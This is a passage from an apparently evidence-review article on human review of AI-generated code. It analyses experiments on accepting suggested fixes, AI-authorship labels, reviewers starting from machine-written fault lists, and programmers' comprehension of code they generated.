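Over-compliance rises from 30% to 45% in both of the complex cases, so the rise alone doesn't show whether people are judging less well or accepting more readily. When they judge less well, they also reject more of the correct fixes, and bad decisions go up by half. When they accept more readily, the extra correct fixes they accept offset most of the harm from the extra wrong ones. Helping people understand the code would suit the first problem, while slowing them down before they accept might suit the second.

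Singh and colleagues' participants let more errors through, but this also doesn't show that any of them skimmed. A person can study a complicated function for ten minutes and still misjudge a fix to it.

Singh and colleagues varied the complexity of the code and the label on the fix, but not the effort it took to accept, so their study can't show whether the one-click button leads people to accept wrong fixes. To test that, they would have needed another group who had to type the fix in before it took effect. Their participants were also reviewing a change, whereas on GitHub the author of the change is usually the one who accepts a reviewer's fix. An author who recently wrote a complex function may judge the fix better than someone new to the code, but may have no such advantage if a coding agent wrote it.

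### No detectable effect of the label

Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect of the label showing where a fix came from. They also found no support for the idea that complexity matters more when the fix comes from an AI.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment in which 37 students were slightly less likely to accept pull requests labelled as a machine's work than those labelled as a person's. If people accept errors because they defer to machines, as research on automation bias suggests, they should accept more wrong fixes with an AI label than with a human one. The machine in the experiment was an automated repair tool from before large language models, but the result gives little support to that explanation.

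People may therefore miss errors because the code is complicated and the answers are ready-made, whether a person or an AI tool supplies them. AI could still cause people to miss more errors, even if they trust it no more than they trust each other. Software can propose fixes faster than any colleague, which leaves people with more to check. If it also produces more complicated code, they will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

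Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human-authored ones. When still uncertain, 43.9% would block approval of an AI-authored pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. These answers describe whole pull requests, which give a reviewer more to worry about than one fix. People may also be less cautious with a real change than they say they are in a questionnaire.

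### An earlier study in which disclosure helped

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reached a different result. The researchers gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs containing code written by Copilot: a puzzle about finding the path with the lowest total through a grid, a calculator and a zoo management system. They had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make representative mistakes. In the zoo program, for instance, the code for creating a lion gave it feathers. Participants had 20 minutes per program to check and repair the code, and they could use Copilot.

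Tang and colleagues told 14 participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other 14 nothing. Of the 14 who were told nothing, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised where the code came from.

| Measure | Knew it was Copilot's code | Did not get this information | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Self-reported effort | 6.39 | 5.60 | 0.042 |
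| Time with eyes fixed on the screen (seconds) | 254 | 207 | 0.050 |
| Time reading the instructions (seconds) | 48.6 | 67.4 | 0.029 |
| Use of features for tracing code | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |

Of the 12 bugs, the informed group fixed about seven on average and the others a little over five. The informed group did better on eight, equally well on three and worse on one. They also worked harder. Both groups left many bugs in place, but the figures don't show how many they had overlooked, because a participant who spotted a bug and ran out of time counts the same as one who never saw it.

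Comments from the interviews suggest how the information might have helped. In the grid puzzle, Copilot had copied the answers to the example cases into the program. One participant was confused by these numbers and assumed they had some special meaning. That assumption is reasonable for a colleague's code, since people seldom type strange numbers into a program for no reason. Someone who knows that a language model wrote the code can drop the assumption sooner.

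### Why the two studies might differ

Tang and colleagues asked participants to repair code, so those who put in more effort could make more repairs by tracing where a value came from, running the program again or rewriting a section. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, however, the measured outcome was whether participants accepted or rejected a fix. A participant could be warier and spend longer on the fix without changing her decision, and the result would look the same as if the label had no effect.

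Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, found signs of this kind of extra attention. They had 32 practitioners review four short Python files, all written by people before ChatGPT existed, and marked some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Different participants saw the same passages with and without the label. Participants looked at the labelled versions for 60% longer, which was about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage and 15 on a 25-line one. Shorter eye movements would have suggested more line-by-line reading, but their length did not change, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people took more time but were no more thorough.

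The researchers put faults in the code but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra seconds helped. The extra time may not be due only to labelling the code as AI-written, because the label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the labelled passage was highlighted on the screen. Of the 32 participants, 14 used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between it and the code, which they could not have done with a notice that said only "written by AI".

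Reviewers could also respond to a label in opposite ways, depending on how much they trust AI. A test manager in Khojah and colleagues' study expected fewer logical errors from AI than from people, and reported paying little attention to code labelled as AI-generated unless there was time to spare. A developer in the same study expected a wider range of mistakes from AI, including ones that tests would not catch, and looked for logical errors. If a label makes some reviewers less careful and others more careful, its average effect can be close to zero even though it changes how nearly all of them review.

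The samples were also small. With 14 people in each group, a few strong programmers on one side could account for much of the gap that Tang and colleagues found. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because a modest effect rarely reaches significance with so few people. The kind of error may matter as well. A reader might expect the Copilot of that time to give a lion feathers, but newer models may make mistakes that are harder to recognize, which would make the label less useful.

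### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

A study with 385 participants sounds large enough to settle the question, but only those who saw an incorrect fix could over-comply. Suppose that half of them did, that each person judged one fix, and that the two labels were evenly divided. That leaves about 96 people per label. If around half of each group accepted the fix, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be:

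√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 96 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 96) ≈ 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 14 points in either direction. On these assumptions, an experiment of this size would detect a real difference of 20 points about four times in five, but a difference of 10 points less than a third of the time. It would miss a difference of 13 points, the gap in bug fixing that Tang and colleagues found, slightly more than half the time, so the two studies may not disagree.

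It is harder still to tell whether complexity matters more for AI fixes. That requires comparing four groups of about 48 people each, which doubles the margin of error to 28 points, so only a very large interaction would stand out. Singh and colleagues treat any differences they saw here as preliminary.

So the lack of an observed effect is evidence that an AI label doesn't greatly change how many wrong fixes people accept. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect, which could matter to a company that merges thousands of fixes a month. It also doesn't show what happens over time, because a programmer who has accepted a hundred good fixes from the same tool may come to trust it in a way that a participant seeing a label in an experiment does not.

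The case for labeling AI code rests mainly on a small study by Tang and colleagues. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, treats the study as strong evidence for disclosure but points out that a label doesn't verify the code. It recommends that teams compare equivalent reviews with and without the label, using their own tools and under the time pressure of their real review queue. If a team also deliberately put errors in the code under review, it could count how many the reviewers caught.

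## Reviewers who start from a machine's list of problems

When an AI tool reviews a pull request first, the human reviewer starts with a list of problems. She can add the list to her own search or let it replace that search. If it replaces her search, she may miss faults that aren't on the list but that she would have found alone. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* using seeded faults, which are errors that researchers put into code so they can count who finds them.

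### Three ways to review a program

The 29 participants had a median of ten years' programming experience, and all but one were working developers. They reviewed small programs such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a tic-tac-toe game. Each of the six programs had a Java and a Python version. The 12 versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines and contained 48 seeded faults in total.

Tufano and colleagues compared three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, participants had no list of problems. In the second, they started from a review that GPT-4 wrote when simply asked for a detailed code review. In the third, they started from a complete list of the seeded faults. The researchers wrote this list themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told participants it was generated automatically. Both kinds of list appeared as comments already in the review, which participants could keep, reword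 or delete before adding their own.

Most of the seeded faults (78% in Java and 64% in Python) made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating code or leaving documentation that didn't match the code. The rest affected what the program did.

GPT-4's review missed one of the serious faults, which was in a program that converts decimal numbers to other formats. Hexadecimal uses base 16, but the faulty version called the conversion function with base 8. Given 255, it would return 377 instead of FF. 377 could pass for a hexadecimal number, and the program would give the right answer for numbers from 0 to 7.

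### More problems reported, but no more seeded faults found

| | No list | GPT-4 list | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on the list (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Listed problems kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded faults in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
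| Total time in minutes (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the problems GPT-4 listed, and their final reviews reported more problems than unaided reviews did. But both groups' reviews included a median of 50% of the seeded faults. GPT-4's lists included 42% of these faults on average.

The extra problems were mostly minor. Two developers who had not taken part rated severity from 1 to 3. The seeded faults averaged 2.2, the other problems that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the other problems on GPT-4's lists averaged 1.6. One item that both developers rated low severity praised a method's logic and suggested adding comments to code that was already fairly clear.

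Reviewers given a list showed no sign of rushing. Their reviews took longer on average with either list, though the differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Even a perfect list saved no time, probably because reviewers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The experiment measured missed errors directly, but these results give little reason to blame skimming for them.

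The 89% also does not show that reviewers accepted machine comments uncritically. The researchers did not plant false problems in the lists, so they could not measure how often reviewers would have kept one.

### Why one might have expected 71%

Suppose a reviewer searches the code alone, finds half of the faults, and then adds everything on GPT-4's list. The list gives her 42% of the faults, and her own search finds half of the remaining 58%:

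0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71

By this estimate, her final review should include about 71% of the seeded faults, but reviewers actually reached only 50%. The gap suggests that people with a list searched less widely for faults that weren't on it.

However, the calculation assumes that a reviewer is just as likely to find a fault that GPT-4 missed as one that it listed. That is doubtful, because some faults are easy for everyone. The more the reviewer and the list overlap, the less the list can add. In every row of this table, the reviewer finds 50% of all faults when working alone:

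| Share she finds alone of faults on the list | Share she finds alone of faults not on the list | Expected total with the list added |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 70% | 36% | 63% |
| 90% | 21% | 54% |
| 100% | 14% | 50% |

The last row is an extreme case in which she would have found every listed fault anyway, so a full search would produce exactly the observed 50%. That is unlikely for 29 different people, but a fair amount of overlap is plausible, so 71% is probably too high a benchmark.

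The calculation also mixes a mean (42%) with a median (50%), because Tufano and colleagues report those figures. It assumes the reviewer keeps every real fault on the list. If she dropped 11% of them and could recover them only through her own search, the expected total would fall to about 69%.

The observed figure is uncertain too. Tufano and colleagues used a logistic regression to compare the odds of finding a seeded fault with and without the GPT-4 list, allowing for the program, the type of fault and the reviewer's experience. The estimated effect of the list was −0.004 on the scale of log odds, with a standard error of 0.351. The 95% range is:

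−0.004 ± 1.96 × 0.351, or about −0.69 to 0.68

Converted back to an odds ratio, this range runs from 0.50 to 1.98, so the list could have halved the odds of finding a fault or almost doubled them. Someone who finds 50% of faults unaided would find between 33% and 66% with the list. The benchmark of 71% is just outside this range, while 63% is inside it. The true range is probably wider, because each person looked for several faults and those results are not independent. Tufano and colleagues warn that their study may have been too small.

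The experiment therefore provides some evidence that reviewers given the list did not also do a full search of their own. It can't rule out a modest benefit or harm from the list. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) goes too far in citing the experiment as proof that starting from an AI review is "counterproductive", since reviewers with the list found the same share of seeded faults as those without it.

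### Where the comments fell

Tufano and colleagues think the lists drew reviewers' attention to the lines of code they mentioned. Their main evidence is that reviewers commented on 484 distinct lines without a list and 371 with GPT-4's list, a drop of 23%.

They did not test this difference statistically, and individual reviewers did not comment on noticeably fewer lines when they had a list. Part of the drop also comes from how the lines were counted. Each version of a program had about two reviewers per condition, and if both kept the same item from the list, its lines counted only once, even if both had gone on to search the whole program.

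Reviewers who received the complete list of seeded faults seem to have kept looking for other problems. They reported 9.6 problems on average, of which 4.0 came from the list, so they added 5.6 of their own. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7 problems, including about two seeded faults (half of the average of four per program), which leaves about 5.7 others. Both groups therefore found a similar number of problems beyond the seeded faults, although these counts don't show how serious the problems were or how much of the program people examined.

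A second reviewer is most useful when she notices things the first one didn't, which is less likely if both start from the same list. A team that requires two approvals may therefore get less protection than it expects if both reviewers read the AI's comments first.

### A single comment from a colleague

Human reviewers can also see each other's comments, so researchers studied this problem before AI reviewers became common. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers each review one of two short Java changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers then counted who found the other two bugs.

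In one change, the comment warned that a value passed to a function might be missing, which reviewers rarely check. In the other, it pointed out an unusual input that the code handled wrongly.

| The comment pointed out | Bug left to find | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing value | Same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| A missing value | Different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
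| A corner case | Same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| A corner case | Different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that a comment can remind people of a kind of bug they usually overlook, and that it doesn't stop them from finding other kinds.

There is strong evidence that the comment works as a reminder, but weaker evidence that it doesn't make reviewers miss other bugs. In both changes, people who saw the comment found the different type of bug slightly less often, which is consistent with a narrower search. The combined figures are 27 of 43 (63%) with the comment and 30 of 42 (71%) without it, a gap of about 9 points with a margin of error of 20 points either way. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would have shown a trivial effect at most. But if the gap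 really is 9 points, reviewers who see a comment miss about one in eight of the other bugs they would have found without it.

The researchers also excluded people who appeared to have skipped or skimmed the change. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it may have removed the people most inclined to rely on a colleague's comment.

So it remains unclear whether a machine's comments narrow a reviewer's search more than a person's do. Neither experiment gave participants the same comments under both a human name and a machine's. Spadini and colleagues also showed only one comment, while GPT-4's lists had about nine items, which may look more like a finished review. Tufano and colleagues put those items into the reviewer's own draft, which she could have submitted without writing anything. Singh and colleagues found no detectable effect of an AI label on whether people accepted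 fixes, so the length of the list and its place in the draft seem at least as likely to matter as whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### Automated comments at work

Reviewers are much choosier in their daily jobs. In *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) gave 59 reviewers at the browser maker Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft a tool that used GPT-4o to suggest review comments. Reviewers accepted 8.1% of the comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft, while Tufano and colleagues' participants kept 89%.

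The default probably explains some of this gap. In the experiment, a comment stayed in the review unless the participant deleted it, while at Mozilla and Ubisoft a reviewer had to choose to add it. Any comment she added also went to a real colleague, who would have to deal with it. The reviewers said many of the comments were trivial or wrong.

The comments may have influenced reviewers even though few were accepted. Reviewers marked another 14.6% of comments at Mozilla and 20.5% at Ubisoft as useful tips but didn't post them. A reviewer can reject a comment and still spend time on the code it mentioned. Reviewers at Ubisoft spent a median of 43 seconds per change on the suggestions, and the study did not count the bugs that reviewers missed.

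*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta of a tool that turned a reviewer's comment into a proposed code change. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these changes, because they felt responsible for checking them. Meta then removed the delay by showing the changes to the code's author and collapsing them for reviewers, but this meant that the author might be the only person to read the proposed fix closely.

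*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports that human reviewers at the software company Atlassian left an average of 2.87 comments on pull requests where the company's AI reviewer had commented, compared with 4.45 where it hadn't. The pull requests with AI comments also had a shorter median time from opening to completion, at 14.4 hours instead of 20.7. The paper presents both results as gains in productivity.

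Fewer human comments could also mean that people searched less. But the tool left an average of 2.1 comments per pull request, so the total hardly changed, and reviewers may have avoided repeating its points. The pull requests it commented on may also have differed from the rest. Human comments did fall after Atlassian introduced the tool across the company, which makes it more likely that the tool caused the drop, but nobody measured whether more bugs got through review.

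Other companies may not have seen the same gain in speed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of AI review agents, cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which automated review was associated with longer average closing times.

Developers disagree about the risk. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar each reviewed two pull requests. An AI assistant gave them a summary and a list of possible problems at the start of one review, and only answered questions during the other. Most preferred the list, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. One participant worried that concentrating on the listed problems might make them miss something else, while another expected colleagues who usually skim a change and approve it to benefit most.

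Both could be right. If a list includes 42% of the faults and everyone who receives it stops there, a reviewer who would have found 10% alone catches far more, while a careful reviewer who would have found 70% catches far fewer. These effects could cancel out in an average such as Tufano and colleagues', as could opposite reactions to an AI label.

### When the list is better than the reviewer

GPT-4 was worse at finding the seeded faults than the reviewers it was supposed to help. Current tools find many more bugs than GPT-4 did, so a reviewer who starts from their list can do well without adding to it.

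OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find errors in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

Some contractors started with the model's comments filled in. They often kept or deleted these comments but less often added new ones. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. Compared with the model's critiques, theirs were no more comprehensive but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors therefore helped mainly by filtering the list, and seem to have found few problems the model had missed.

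Whether that is good enough depends on the comparison. Suppose a modern tool lists 80% of the faults in a program and the reviewer would find 50% alone. If she relies entirely on the list, 20% of the faults escape, which is much better than the 50% that would escape without it. If she also searches as thoroughly as before, and independently of the tool, the share found is:

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90

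Only 10% escape in that case. Relying on the list therefore lets through twice as many errors as a full search, though still far fewer than the reviewer would miss unaided. The remaining errors may also be the ones that most need a human reviewer. A tool that hasn't been given the railway's rule about twelve-year-olds won't flag `age < 12`, and a reviewer who knows the rule will catch the error only if she reads that line.

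Researchers do not yet seem to have repeated the seeded-fault experiment with the tools of 2025 and 2026. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still cites Tufano and colleagues as its controlled evidence that people may rely too much on automated reviews. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (November 2026) describes the evidence on review quality and speed as mixed, and cites a literature review that found too little research on how people and AI review code together. Kamalı and colleagues call for studies that compare human-only, AI-only and combined reviews. Such a study would be most informative if it counted the faults on the machine's list separately from those missing from it, because a rise in the total could hide a fall in what people find for themselves. It could also include a group that sees the list only after finishing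 its own review, as Tufano and colleagues recommend and a later section discusses.

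## Finding faults in generated code and in code one wrote oneself

The reviewers in these experiments checked code that somebody else had written. A programmer who asks a chat assistant for a function didn't work out the code herself either, but it isn't new to her, because she described the problem, read at least some of the answer and probably ran it. If the code breaks later, she may well have to find the fault.

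In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one small Java program by hand and produce another with a chat model. The participants then looked for faults that the researchers had added to both programs and to a third program they had never seen.

### Three small programs

One program removed the line break at the end of a piece of text, another turned a percentage into a grade, and the third calculated an invoice. Each participant wrote one program by hand, produced another with the model and only read a description of the third, and the assignment varied from person to person. Participants learned which condition applied to a program after reading its description, so they had little reason to read it less carefully in the hope of getting help. The researchers also didn't tell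 participants in advance that they would have to find faults, because people who expect this might study their code unusually hard.

The participants' programs had to pass a set of tests that the researchers had prepared. An experimenter then made four small changes to each of them, and the unfamiliar program contained five. Such changes are called mutations. The code still compiled, but it now gave wrong results or crashed. Here is a constructed example for the line-break task, before any change:

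```
if (text.endsWith("\n")) {
    return text.substring(0, text.length() - 1);
}
return text;
```

The second line returns everything except the last character. An off-by-one mutation would change `- 1` to `- 2`, and the function would then turn "ticket" plus a line break into "ticke". The changed line doesn't look odd, and it would even be correct for text from Windows, where a line break takes up two characters.

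Participants saw the task description, an example and the altered code, and marked whatever they thought was wrong. They had to work inside the researchers' application without any other tools, so they relied on reading and memory.

| | Written by hand | Generated with the model | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Markings that were wrong | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |
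| Average time on the hunt | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per mutation found (modelled) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Found mutations credited to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

The modelled times come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people, tasks and the order of the tasks.

People did much better on code they had generated than on unfamiliar code. They evidently learn something about the code by writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them into a program. But they missed 28 of the 140 faults in code they had generated, compared with 16 of 140 in code they wrote themselves. If people missed faults at the same rates in ordinary work, generated code would need about 43% fewer faults per line than handwritten code for the same number to go unnoticed.

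The evidence for a difference between generated and hand-written code is not strong. People needed an estimated 21.7% less time per fault in their own code (95% range about 1% to 38%, p = 0.043). The test used seconds per mutation, which combines how fast people worked with how many faults they found. Oertel and colleagues did not test the 12 extra faults separately.

### Remembering a line and understanding it

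Memory may account for most of the gap. Participants found 124 faults in hand-written code and 112 in generated code. Multiplying these by the shares they credited to memory gives a rough breakdown:

| | Written by hand | Generated with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Faults added | 140 | 140 |
| Found from memory | 74 | 38 |
| Left to find in other ways | 66 | 102 |
| Found in other ways | 50 | 74 |
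| Share of those left that people found | 76% | 72% |

Excluding the faults they remembered, people did almost equally well on both kinds of code, and only a little better than the 67% they managed on unfamiliar code. This comparison relies on people's own accounts of how they found each fault, and someone who remembers a line may also understand it. Oertel and colleagues raise the same concern, noting that participants who rated their understanding of a program one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 20% less time per fault, which suggests that the task measured more than recall.

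Remembering the original line helps a programmer find only the faults that somebody adds later. Suppose she wrote `age <= 12` in the railway's fare function and a colleague changed it to `age < 12`. She might notice the change. If she had originally typed `<` herself, the line would look as she remembered it, and she would have no reason to stop and check it.

Critics of suggestion tools worry about errors that are in the code from the start. In this experiment, the generated and hand-written programs had passed the same tests before the faults were introduced. The results are therefore evidence that people know generated code less well, but they don't show that people miss more errors when they accept it.

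### "Tests pass, zap, done"

The interviews contain more direct evidence of skimming. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described the process as "tests pass, zap, done" and left any problems to a future self. Skimming was not necessarily careless, because the researchers' tests would catch many errors.

Participants also didn't spend the time they saved on extra checking. In screen recordings, 25 ran the supplied tests on their hand-written program and 27 on their generated one, and Oertel and colleagues saw no obvious difference in other kinds of checking.

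Programming took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the model, a saving of about 10 minutes. Finding faults took 30 seconds longer in generated code, so a programmer would need to do it about 20 times to use up the saving. By that measure the model was well worth using, although the extra faults missed in generated code could easily take up more than 10 minutes of someone's time.

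That calculation may not hold for larger programs. Each task required only one method, the Java term for a function, and the search for faults took place in the same session. A programmer who returns to a large system after six months may have forgotten most of what she wrote, which would reduce the advantage of having written it. But she may still remember why she designed it that way, which someone who only accepted the design may never have known.

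The model was also weak by current standards: a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough to run locally, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. In trials beforehand, it failed the grade task on the first attempt ten times out of ten when given only the description. Participants who had to correct its mistakes probably learned something about the code, and a stronger model would have given them less reason to examine it. Oertel and colleagues note, however, that a better model might write code closer to what people expect, which would be easier to follow.

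In a further, unplanned analysis, people who kept more of the model's lines took longer to find each fault, as did people who copied more of the task description into their prompts. People who did both took longer than those who did only one. Participants chose how to use the model, so these habits may reflect low interest or skill rather than cause the slower search.

### Fewer mistakes to learn from

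Five participants thought that the errors they made while programming helped them later, because they knew where the code was likely to go wrong. A larger experiment supports this idea. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

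The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale (p = 0.010), or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, reports a slightly wider gap in its summary, with averages of 50% and 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors, and smallest on questions about reading code. Programmers with AI ran into a median of one error while working, compared with three for those without it. Some of the errors made without AI came from misusing Trio, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that people learned the library by fixing them. If they are right, tools that write correct code may leave people less able to recognise incorrect code. However, the quiz had only 14 questions, so the debugging result is based on only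 a handful, and Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison in advance.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted them into six patterns of use. Twelve people relied on the assistant to write or debug their code, and their patterns averaged between 24% and 39%. Another 12 asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and their patterns averaged between 65% and 86%, about as good as working without AI or better. Each pattern covered only two to seven people, though, and curious programmers may both ask more questions and learn more. To find out whether engagement itself helps, researchers would have to require it, as they did in a trial of forced explanations covered in a later section.

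Nine people who mostly typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as the nine who pasted it. In the Clover experiment, however, students who typed out suggestions failed fewer attention checks. Both results could be true, since copying a line symbol by symbol might help someone notice a wrong sign without teaching them how the library works.

Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered a library, not the participants' own programs. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, in *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), came closer to testing whether people know what they have produced. They gave 69 students, researchers and professional developers two tasks each, one with any AI tools they liked and one without. After each task, an OpenAI model wrote technical questions about the code the person had just finished. The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without.

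The median participant, though, completed more than twice as much of the task with AI. Someone who produces more code may be asked about more of it, so having more to remember could explain part of the lower score. A team might accept that lower score in exchange for more completed work, provided nobody expects the programmer to explain every line.

People may understand code less well when they use a coding agent instead of a chat assistant, because agents edit the files themselves. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found in *(Im)Paired Programming* that agents helped people finish an initial task but left them understanding the code less well and did not prepare them to extend it without an agent. According to Oertel and colleagues, the study compared 54 students who built a website with either an agent or a chatbot.

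Balepur and colleagues also found lower comprehension among people who accepted edits automatically or pasted in their prompts. This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking unread suggestions with poor understanding, but it is a correlation. People who care less about the code may be more willing to let edits through.

### When the averages show no loss

Two smaller studies found no clear difference in comprehension. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java code, three with Google's Gemini chatbot available and three without. They then answered four questions about each piece without the chatbot. They averaged 3.22 correct answers after using AI and 3.23 after reading without it.

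Students got every question right on about half of the pieces of code, so the quiz was too easy to reveal much. But roughly a quarter of the students relied on the chatbot's explanation instead of the code. One "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code", and another felt that a long, confusing explanation hid information that would have been clear from the code.

An explanation can help or hinder someone looking for an error. If it describes the fare function as giving half price to children "under 12", a reader who knows the railway's rule may spot the fault more easily in English than in code. If it gives the age as "12 and under", because such functions normally work that way, it hides the error. White and colleagues planted no faults, so they couldn't tell which happens more often.

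White and colleagues found that reading took more effort with AI. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm buzzed every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People react more slowly when they are concentrating on something else, and students reacted 11.2% more slowly with AI, even when moments of typing were excluded. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when the chatbot was no longer available. The students did not report any extra effort. White and colleagues suspect that the students were comparing the explanation with the code, so their slower reactions may partly reflect careful checking.

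Alakmeh and Fritz, who worked on the eye-tracking study of unread suggestions, also worked on *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 21 students to add a registration page to a web application with more than 200 files. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others could use only ordinary web resources. All the students then added a similar login page without outside help. Oertel and colleagues summarise the result as no major difference in comprehension between the groups.

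The study had only about ten people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect on comprehension. If AI lowered comprehension as much as it lowered quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, a study of this size would detect the effect only about a third of the time.

Alakmeh and colleagues think the average hides large differences between developers, and they describe three types. "Self-sufficient" developers understood and carried out the change themselves. "Understanding-gated" developers made their own plan but relied on AI to carry it out. "AI-steered" developers worked quickly with AI, understood little and struggled once it was gone.

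These types are plausible and resemble Shen and Tamkin's patterns. But the researchers derived them partly from participants' performance and questionnaires, so we would expect the types to differ in performance and understanding. A stronger test would sort new participants by how they use AI before anyone looks at their scores.

### Damage to understanding and damage to the code

Programmers have long used "technical debt" to mean shortcuts that make code harder to change later. Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses "cognitive debt" for a different problem, the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. The code may be well organised and pass its tests while nobody on the team can explain how it works. Oertel and colleagues apply the term to individuals, saying a person has cognitive debt when they understand the software too poorly for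 the task at hand.

Storey describes a student team whose project stalled in its eighth week, when simple changes kept breaking other parts of the program. The students blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. They also hadn't written their reasons down, and Storey calls this lack of a record "intent debt". The railway would have the same problem if nobody had recorded that twelve-year-olds travel at half price.

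One anecdote can't show that AI caused the trouble, and student projects stalled long before language models. But it does illustrate why researchers need to measure damage to the code separately from damage to the author's knowledge of it. Asking people to find faults in their own code tests what they know, so to test the code itself, researchers have to give it to someone who had no part in writing it.

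In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI assistants is harder for other people to extend. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, either with or without AI assistants. In the second phase, new participants each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI. If AI had left the code in a worse state, the participants extending the AI-assisted solutions should have taken longer.

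Newcomers took a median of 136 minutes when the code had been written with AI and 173 minutes when it had been written without it. Times varied so much that this difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.56). If one picked a newcomer from each group at random, the one with AI-assisted code would have finished first about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected if AI made no difference.

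The result doesn't rule out moderate harm either. Borg and colleagues also estimated that newcomers extended code from habitual AI users about 12% faster on average, but the 95% range ran from 45% faster to 32% slower. The researchers didn't count escaped errors either, so a newcomer could have finished quickly and left a fault behind.

Even so, this is the best evidence here on whether other people can maintain AI-assisted code, and it shows no sign that they find it harder. This is compatible with the losses that Oertel et al. and Martin-Lopez et al. measured. A newcomer never had the author's knowledge, so it matters to her that the author lacks it only if she needs to ask the author a question.

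Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, when most participants used code completion or chat, and nobody handed the entire first task to an agent. Two of the heaviest AI users may give a better idea of what came next. They added 3,094 and 10,788 lines to a system of about 2,500. Their code scored highest in the first phase on an automatic measure of how easy code is to maintain, but whoever took over the larger version had to find their way around more than five times as much code as in the original system.

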